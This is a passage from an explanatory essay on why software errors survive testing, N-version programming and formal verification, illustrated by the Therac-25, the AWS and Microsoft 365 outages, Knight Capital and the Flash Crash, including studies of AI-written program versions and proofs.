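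The error behind the Tyler accidents was also present in an earlier machine, the Therac-20, where it had never hurt anyone. The Therac-20 had interlocks, which are devices that prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state, and protective circuits that worked independently of the computer. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students began using it. This could happen three times a week and then stop for months. After the Tyler accidents, he found that new students edited the settings in unusual ways and that some sequences of edits triggered the same error, but the protective circuits had stopped the beam each time.

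These circuits had protected patients but also made the error look like a minor electrical fault. AECL reused Therac-20 routines in the new machine but left out some of the old hardware protection because the computer could do the same checks. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared code. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors because, it said, extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10<sup>-11</sup>, without justifying the figure.

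Leveson and Turner conclude that AECL could not have made the machine safe by correcting each error as it was found, because complex software nearly always contains another one. The Yakima accident supports this view. By then AECL had prepared, but not installed, a set of changes in response to the Tyler accidents, including a circuit that would shut off the beam after one abnormally strong pulse, whatever the cause. An AECL manager said these changes would have prevented the Yakima overdose, even though nobody yet knew about the counter error. In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment until it had a hardware interlock on the turntable and further software corrections.

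Hardware protection has since become less independent of software. Some thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

### The Amazon Web Services outage, 2025

In the Therac-25, a person's edits raced against a program. Two copies of the same program can also race each other, as happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on the night of 19 October 2025. Many AWS services depend on its database service, DynamoDB. Before connecting to DynamoDB, a program looks up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which AWS updates automatically as it adds machines or as machines fail.

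The automation has two parts. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Programs called Enactors then write the plan into the DNS records. AWS runs three Enactors in separate locations, so that updates can continue if one of them fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of them came into conflict in northern Virginia:

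1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one already in use. It then began to update the records one by one, but unusually long delays forced it to keep retrying.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it to every record.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up process to delete plans much older than the one it had just applied.
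4. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached the main DynamoDB record for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check that the old plan was the newer of the two was by now out of date, and it did not check again.
5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now the live one. This removed every address from the main record.

New connections to DynamoDB through its main address in the region immediately began to fail. The steps would have been harmless in a different order. If the first Enactor had finished sooner, the newer plan would have replaced the older one as usual, and the clean-up would have deleted only plans no longer in use. The spare Enactors were meant to make the system more reliable, but they also allowed a newer plan to overtake an older one.

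AWS calls the race condition a "latent defect" but does not say whether the designers had specified only one check. If the specification required that an older plan must never replace a newer one, the code failed to meet it. If it required only a check at the start, the programmers implemented it correctly and the error was in the specification.

The automation could not repair the damage because deleting the live plan had left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. AWS's engineers identified the DNS records as the source of the problem after 50 minutes. They had to correct the records by hand and had restored them all by 2.25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the outage began.

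Other AWS services took much longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, uses a management program that must regularly renew a "lease" on each physical machine. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, and many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that its attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The program was repeating a step that normally helps a system recover, as the message switch at NATS did when it kept resending the flight plan that had shut down NATS's computers. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management computers. The leases were back in place by 5.28 a.m.

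A backlog of network updates followed. New servers went into use before their network connections were ready, so automatic health checks failed on working equipment and took it out of service. At 9.36 a.m. engineers switched off this automatic response and brought the equipment back. The disruption ended at 2.20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began. It also made the messaging service Signal unavailable for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race and add further protections.

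### What triggered the errors

All three systems had worked well before they failed. The Patriot's software was about 20 years old, although the incomplete change to its clock conversion was recent. The Therac-25 in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first overdose there. AWS's Enactors normally finished so quickly that a single check at the start was enough.

The Patriot failed because it had run for so long, the machine in Tyler failed because the operator typed quickly, and DynamoDB failed because of the order in which two processes finished. In Yakima, the operator gave a command at the one moment when the program was not checking the turntable. These conditions had little to do with the missile, prescription or plan that the program was handling. An engineer could have run the program again with the same data and seen it work, as AECL's engineers did in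 Tyler when they typed too slowly to trigger the error.

A program's good record is therefore weak evidence that it has no such errors, unless the record includes the conditions that trigger them. The evidence is even weaker when people start to use the system differently. For example, the Army kept a missile battery running in one place for days, though it was designed for stays of a few hours, and AECL reused code from a machine with protective circuits in one that relied largely on software for safety.

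## Why testing and proof leave errors behind

Engineers can check a program in three ways, all of which can let errors through. They can run it for a long time and, if it does not fail, calculate how strong that evidence of reliability is. They can have several teams write the same program and compare the outputs. They can also prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

### What a clean test shows

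Suppose that a program fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e<sup>−λT</sup>. If λ is high, a long clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high values of λ. To rule out a given rate with confidence C, testers need a run so long that a program with that rate would complete it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e<sup>−λT</sup> equal to 1 − C and solving for λ gives the highest rate that is still plausible after T clean hours:

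λ = −ln(1 − C) / T

For 99 per cent confidence, the system must run without failure for about 4.6 times the target interval between failures, because −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. For 95 per cent confidence, it must run without failure for about three times that interval.

| Target: at most one failure in | Clean hours needed (95%) | Clean hours needed (99%) | Years of running (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
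| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,600 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 46,000 | 5 |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million | 525 |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 525,000 |

The usual limit for critical systems in civil aircraft is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, although it formally excludes software errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, object to this exemption. They also point out that the limit is less extreme than it looks, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once.

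Testing cannot show that a program meets such a limit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. An observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it no better than an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing.

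Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, so engineers can simulate far more hours of operation. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the result then depends more heavily on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the output is correct.

The formula also works for flight plans or patients instead of hours. NATS's program had handled 15 million flight plans before the failure in 2023. At 99 per cent confidence, this record rules out only failure rates above about one in 3.3 million plans. NATS was handling nearly 3 million plans a year, so its record was compatible with almost one shutdown a year. The Therac-25 in Tyler had treated 500 patients before its first overdose, which at the same confidence rules out only rates above about one in 110 patients.

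Even these modest conclusions assume that the tests resemble real use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the test, and that "very similar" is not good enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. A customer may not know about the mode, and the supplier's operating records probably leave it out. If the customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail there despite a perfect record elsewhere.

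The program may also depend on something nobody thought to vary. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not use GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

The formula also requires testers to notice every failure. In 1985, staff in Yakima did not at first blame the Therac-25 for a patient's burns, so a count of successful treatments would have included that patient.

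Testing usually reveals some failures, and engineers correct the errors behind them. The program then improves, but more and more slowly, because the errors that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average wait for the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the errors each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

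A correction can also introduce a new error, as the incomplete change to the Patriot's clock conversion did. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident in a correction is to run the program for a long time again.

### Voting between separate versions

N-version programming is one possible way round these limits. Separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The leading advocate of this method was Algirdas Avižienis, who later helped to write the standard account of how programming mistakes lead to harm.

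Butler and Finelli show why the idea was attractive. Suppose three versions each process one input per second and each fail on one input in a million. Testers could establish that failure rate in under two months. A single version would fail about once every 280 hours, far too often for an aircraft. But if the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, or three in a trillion. The voting system would fail only about once in 93 million hours.

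Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities, about 3,000 miles apart, to each write their own version of the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

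Six versions never failed, and the worst gave the right output on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that the expected number would have been about 127 if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not with the limited precision of the program's comparisons. More than one tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

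Programs written independently can also fail together without containing the same mistake, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each program has a one in ten chance of failing on any hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 1 per cent × 1/10 × 1/10 of inputs, which is one in 10,000, or 100 times as many.

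Avižienis and several of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a "casual programming process" in a classroom rather than the rigorous process of N-version programming. In their view, the problem was too small to allow much variety between versions, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and better methods would have removed most of the errors. They also said their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results. Programmers there had found 82 errors before accepting the programs, and only one pair of these errors was identical.

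Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their versions had failed on average on only 0.07 per cent of inputs, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published figures. The UCLA group had counted identical errors but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which is what matters in a vote. The UCLA specification was ten times as long partly because it prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

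The strongest part of the reply is a replication. A NASA-led group had 20 programs written at four universities, using a method close to the one the critics preferred, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group. The critics had no comparable test in which programs did fail independently. Their objection about scale was stronger, since all of these experiments used small programs written by students. Professionals might do better, although one of Knight and Leveson's participants had more than ten years' experience and still wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as a program by a student with no experience.

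Voting among three versions still cut the average failure rate in Knight and Leveson's experiment from 0.0007 to 0.00004, or about 18-fold. However, the failure counts in their paper imply that versions that failed independently would have cut it to about 0.000001. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

Measuring how often good versions fail together is also very hard. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years, probably see no shared failure and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. To rule out shared failures at a given rate, they would need as many hours without a shared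 failure as they would need without any failure to show the same for a single program, so voting doesn't remove the need for impossibly long tests.

When a system can stop safely, separate versions can also be used to stop it if they disagree. The slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 had two different control programs, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither system needed a way to determine which program was right. But if both programs made the same mistake, the system would keep running.

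### Versions written by AI

The practical objection to N-version programming used to be that three versions cost about three times as much as one. AI coding tools have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five such tools, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. More than half of these 48 then had no failures on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

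Many of the programs that failed had the same geometry error. They had to check whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points when they should have used the smallest circle that contains them. The first circle can be much larger than the second if the points are nearly in line. Programs written with different tools and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

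Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI is useful. Across all possible groups of three, voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one very bad program caused more than half of all single-version failures, and without it the single-version average would have been about 173. Voting protected the system well from this outlier but much less from the shared mistake in geometry, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

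*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, testing 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting between five versions raised the share of problems solved without any mistakes from 88 to 91 per cent. This was 44 per cent of the gain that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30 per cent when all the versions came from the same model. Using different models helped much more than changing the language or the instructions. The problems were short, contest-style exercises, and newer models have come out since both studies, so the failure rates are probably out of date. The finding that versions fail together is harder to dismiss, because the same thing happened with programs written by people 40 years earlier.

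### Formal verification

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tries. One common method is to find a property that should always hold, show that it holds at the start, and show that no step of the program can break it. The property then holds however long the program runs.

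A counter error in the Therac-25 made the machine skip its turntable check. To prove that the check always took place, an engineer would have had to show that the counter could never return to zero during set-up, and the proof would have failed at 255, where the next addition gives zero. A tester would have found the same error only by giving the "set" command at exactly the right moment. AECL's correction would have made the proof possible.

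In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The best-known advance since then is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the central program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor). Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows its specification. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, the proof rules out whole classes of common coding errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes data beyond the space reserved for it.

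The 2009 proof assumed the correctness of the hardware, some low-level assembly code and the compiler, which translates the code that people write into instructions for the processor. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, later extended the proof to the translated program, so it no longer relied on the compiler. But some assumptions about the physical world always remain. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof does not apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory. The kernel may also behave in ways that users do not expect if the specification does not cover that behavior.

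In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provided some. It covered three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent. The systems' developers had proved that the central protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, were correct. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no protocol errors, although such errors are common in similar systems without proofs.

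They did find 16 other errors. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects each system to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for instance, treated a single read from the network as a client's whole request, and it could crash when only part had arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data, much as an old plan overwrote a newer one at AWS.

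Three more errors were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification, for example, did not require the system to carry out each request only once, so a duplicated message could make it carry out the same request twice.

The three systems were prototypes, and three is too few to estimate how often verified software fails. But the proofs worked where the developers applied them, and the errors were in a few hundred lines of code and specification around the edges. Ordinary testing is well suited to that part of a system, and Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for it that could detect 13 of the 16 errors.

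### Proofs written by AI

People used to write most of these proofs by hand, and a proof was often much longer than the program. AI can now write many of them, which makes formal verification practical for more software. A proof checker applies the same fixed rules to every proof, so engineers do not have to trust the AI that wrote it. If the AI makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the AI can try again. But the checker itself has to be sound, and an AI that makes thousands of attempts may be more likely than a person to come across a flaw like those in IronFleet's tools.

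Even when proofs take less work to produce, they do not show that the specification is right. Suppose somebody asks for a program to sort a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. An AI can suggest such requirements, but somebody still has to decide whether they describe what people need. This is fairly easy for sorting but much harder for landing an aircraft. A proof of the A320's software could have confirmed that the spoilers extended only under the specified conditions, but the aircraft at Warsaw would still have run off the runway.

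Cheap AI-written versions of a program can help find gaps in its specification. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, some programs disagreed with the reference program because the specification was unclear about how to measure an angle. Engineers can look for such disagreements and clarify the wording before a system goes into service. But this works only if the versions interpret the specification differently. If every version assumed that a waypoint name appears only once in a flight plan, their agreement would hide the gap until a plan like the one at NATS arrived. A proof that relied on the same assumption would be valid, but it would not apply to that plan.

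## How an error becomes a loss at machine speed

When something triggers an error that testing and proof have missed, the loss depends on how fast the system does harm and how long it goes on. A simple model is:

loss = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to understand + time to stop)

The rate can be in dollars a minute, wrong decisions a day or any other suitable unit. Suppose a clerk misreads a rule and overpays every claim by £10. At six claims an hour, the mistake costs £60 an hour, and if a supervisor takes a 40-hour week to find and correct it, the total is £2,400. A program that makes the same mistake on 6,000 claims an hour loses £2,400 in 2.4 minutes. To keep the loss the same, the supervisor would have to find and correct the mistake 1,000 times as fast.

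### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. For 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, SMARS traded shares that no customer had asked for, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back almost ten years. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

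SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled, but nobody tested it again. The error had no effect for seven years because no order called the function.

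In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Over several days from 27 July, technicians copied the new code onto the eight SMARS servers, but one technician missed a server, where the flag still switched on Power Peg. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

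Installing the code in stages gave Knight little protection because the exchange's programme had not started. The servers had no real orders of the new kind to process, so a server without the code was not visibly different from the others.

The first signs came before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. Some eligible orders for early trading reached SMARS, and from 8.01 an internal system sent automatic emails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of these emails before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

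After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending out small orders in rapid sequence because it had no working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. This was about 19,000 trades per customer order and 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back.

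Senior staff almost immediately saw a large position building up as the market opened, but it was in an account that collected leftover trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it was coming from. The account had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit in the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Its monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and in heavy trading it fell behind and showed inaccurate figures.

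Knight's technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they undid the latest change, which is often a sensible first response to a failure. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which put the old code back in use. New orders carrying the flag then triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

### The cost of each minute

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, it would have lost about $51 million if it had stopped SMARS after five minutes.

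This is only an approximation, because the rate was probably much lower at first. Only one server malfunctioned until the technicians removed the new code from the others. The SEC does not say when they did this. If they did it after 20 minutes, and each malfunctioning server lost money at the same rate, one server malfunctioned for 20 minutes and all eight for the next 25. That makes 220 server-minutes (20 + 8 × 25), at about $2.1 million each. The loss after five minutes would have been about $10 million.

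Knight's trading also moved prices against it. A firm that buys a very large number of shares pushes the price up, so it pays more for the later ones, and the price tends to fall again when it sells. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. If the price moves in proportion to the amount traded, the loss grows with the square of that amount, so trading for twice as long costs four times as much. On that assumption, five minutes of trading would have cost Knight about $6 million.

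| Loss if SMARS had stopped after | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | $51m | $153m | $307m | $460m |
| One server for 20 minutes, then eight | $10m | $31m | $209m | $460m |
| Loss grows with the square of the amount traded | $6m | $51m | $204m | $460m |

The last two rows are illustrations, and both effects probably operated together. In each row, more than half of the loss comes in the last 15 minutes, so assuming a constant rate probably overstates what Knight lost in the first few minutes and understates what it lost by letting the failure continue.

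Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send out wrong orders. After the much larger loss in 2012, it had serious capital problems, and within a year its parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm. Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to have automatic trading limits.

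### The Microsoft 365 outage, 2026

In the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026, automatic systems spread an error, whereas Knight's technicians had spread theirs to more servers by hand. Most people who tried to use Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not reach their mailboxes. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

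All connections to Exchange Online pass through a large group of servers called a gateway. In July, Microsoft began installing an update on these servers to fix an earlier problem, but the update contained a latent error. Microsoft released it in stages over several weeks, saw no problems, and then ran it worldwide for more than three months. These details come from Microsoft's preliminary report, which Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, obtained for *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

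The error involved a lock, which lets one process use a shared resource while the others wait. Under heavy load, so many processes on a gateway server could be waiting for the same lock that the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, which can run more processes at once. Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*.

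Three conditions together triggered the error. The first was extra traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service. Microsoft has two gateways, built differently so that the same fault is less likely to stop both. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams ran into trouble and switched automatically from the other gateway to the one that Exchange Online used. The second condition was that nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was out of service. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes this to planned maintenance, although the preliminary report had attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. The third was the daily peak in North American traffic. Microsoft believes that the gateway could normally have handled all three at once, and that they caused an outage only because of the error.

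When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management moved its users to servers that were still working. This works when one server has a broken disk, but here every server ran the faulty update, and the extra traffic made the remaining servers more likely to fail. More than 80 per cent of the servers stopped responding in under two hours.

A made-up example shows how such a failure can spread. Suppose 100 servers share 10,000 units of traffic equally, and each fails if it carries more than 120. Normally each carries 100. If 14 servers are out of service, the other 86 carry about 116 each, which is still below the limit. If another service then adds 5 per cent to the traffic, the load rises to 122 each, and one server fails. The remaining 85 now carry almost 124 each, and every further failure adds to the load on the rest. Microsoft's servers did not have such an exact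 limit, and isolated servers began to fail in some regions after the Teams traffic arrived but before the first alert.

Two protections that might have contained the failure did not. Microsoft divides its gateway into regional units with barriers between them, but a separate issue prevented the barriers from working. Microsoft also had a second, separately designed gateway, which is the usual defence against a common-cause failure. Teams and some other services could move to it, but Exchange Online, the service that most needed it, was too large.

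### Why the recovery took a day

Engineers received a high-priority alert as the outage began. They could see that the gateway servers were under heavy load, but took three hours to establish that this was because so many other servers had failed. The obvious explanation was that traffic had grown, since American offices were busy and Teams had recently moved to the same gateway.

It is hard to tell from the load on a single server which of the two explanations is correct. In the example above, the load on each working server doubles whether traffic doubles or half the servers fail. Adding servers should help if traffic has grown, but if the servers share an error that high load triggers, new ones with the same software may fail as soon as they receive traffic.

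By then, acting quickly could no longer prevent the collapse, because the gateway had reached its worst point in the first two hours. The timeline combines times from Information Age, Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026).

| Time from the first alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 hours before | Teams traffic moves to the gateway used by Exchange Online |
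| 0 | Engineers receive a high-priority alert |
| Under 2 hours | More than 80 per cent of gateway servers have stopped responding |
| 3 hours | Engineers establish that failed servers, not growing traffic, explain the load |
| 5 hours 40 minutes | Restarts and other measures have not worked |
| 15 hours | Engineers begin to install a fix |
| 22 hours | Email on the web works normally worldwide |
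| 23 hours 50 minutes | The outage ends |

Engineers restarted many servers, but waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. In the same example, if only 17 of the 86 servers still work, each receives about 618 units of traffic. Restarting one more reduces this to 583, which is nearly five times what a server can carry. Even restarting every failed server at once would not help, because each of the 86 would again receive 122 units, too many for it to carry. The engineers would have to hold back some traffic, bring in more capacity or remove the error. AWS's engineers limited incoming work for the same reason in 2025.

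Removing the error was slow as well. Microsoft's tools for quickly undoing recent changes could not quickly undo one made months earlier, and its automatic recovery system was not designed for a failure on this scale. Engineers had to write a new update that returned the faulty code to its earlier state. They then took groups of servers offline, installed the update, restarted the servers and gradually returned them to service, according to *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026). They started with Asia-Pacific and moved on to Europe.

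The loss is harder to calculate than Knight's. Microsoft's preliminary report did not include the number of affected users, although EconoTimes notes that people in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour. The severity also varied by region and over time, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report. Redmond's own organisation, for example, was affected for nearly 18 hours instead of 24. Microsoft gave incoming messages extra time to arrive, so the outage delayed email instead of destroying it. A delay can still do harm when a message is urgent, and authorities in Japan, Singapore and Australia said the outage had affected some of their operations.

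### The Flash Crash, 2010

Microsoft ran all the systems involved in its outage and could eventually work out how they had affected one another. In a financial market, many firms run programs that react to one another's trades, and no firm can see how all the other firms' programs work.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, focused on a sale by a mutual fund company. The company wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went.

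The rule was based on the assumption that the market can absorb more sales when trading volume is higher. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but together ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although few buyers were keeping the contracts. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of similar size.

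If this account is right, the program contained a specification error much like the one in the A320 at Warsaw. The program's designers relied on a measurement that usually indicates the condition they cared about, but this time it did not. Nobody has suggested that the program failed to follow its rule.

Critics doubt that this sale caused the crash. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, pointed out that the sale made up only 1.3 per cent of the contract's volume that day, and that more than half of the selling took place while prices were recovering. Nanex, a market-data company, examined the individual trades and argued that the program mostly offered contracts at or above the current price and waited for buyers, which should have put little pressure on the market.

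CME's first point is weak, because a large part of the volume came from traders who bought and quickly resold. A seller of 75,000 contracts needs buyers who will keep them, and total volume does not show how many of those there are. The timing of the sale and Nanex's evidence are harder to dismiss. Another seller, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel, and US prosecutors said that he had contributed to the crash. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

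The role of the high-frequency traders is also less clear than it first appeared. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records that identified the account behind each E-Mini trade, and found that these firms traded in much the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. The crash could therefore have come from ordinary programs meeting unusually heavy selling, without anyone's program malfunctioning or suddenly changing its behaviour.

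### Price jumps too fast for people

The Flash Crash lasted long enough for people to watch it happen. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, looked for much shorter events in US share prices between January 2006 and February 2011. They counted a crash or spike whenever a share's price ticked down or up at least ten times in a row and moved by more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, about 14 per trading day.

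Johnson and colleagues found that the statistical pattern of price crashes changed at durations of about 650 milliseconds, and that of price spikes at about 950 milliseconds. They interpreted these durations as the point below which people drop out and programs trade only with other programs. For comparison, they cite evidence that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in danger.

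The count is good evidence that prices often moved faster than anyone could respond, but weaker evidence about the cause. One large order can use up all the offers at one price, then the next, and so on through ten prices in a few milliseconds. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) examined similar events in four especially volatile months and attributed most of them to a type of order that trades on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. A person could decide to send such an order, so a very fast price movement does not by itself show that programs were reacting to one another.

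A later study, *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018), examined larger price movements over ten-second periods. On average, high-frequency traders helped to limit a sharp movement in a single share by trading against it, but they added to the pressure on prices when several shares moved sharply at once. This finding fits Johnson and colleagues' concern about the market as a whole better than their focus on thousands of separate jumps in individual shares.

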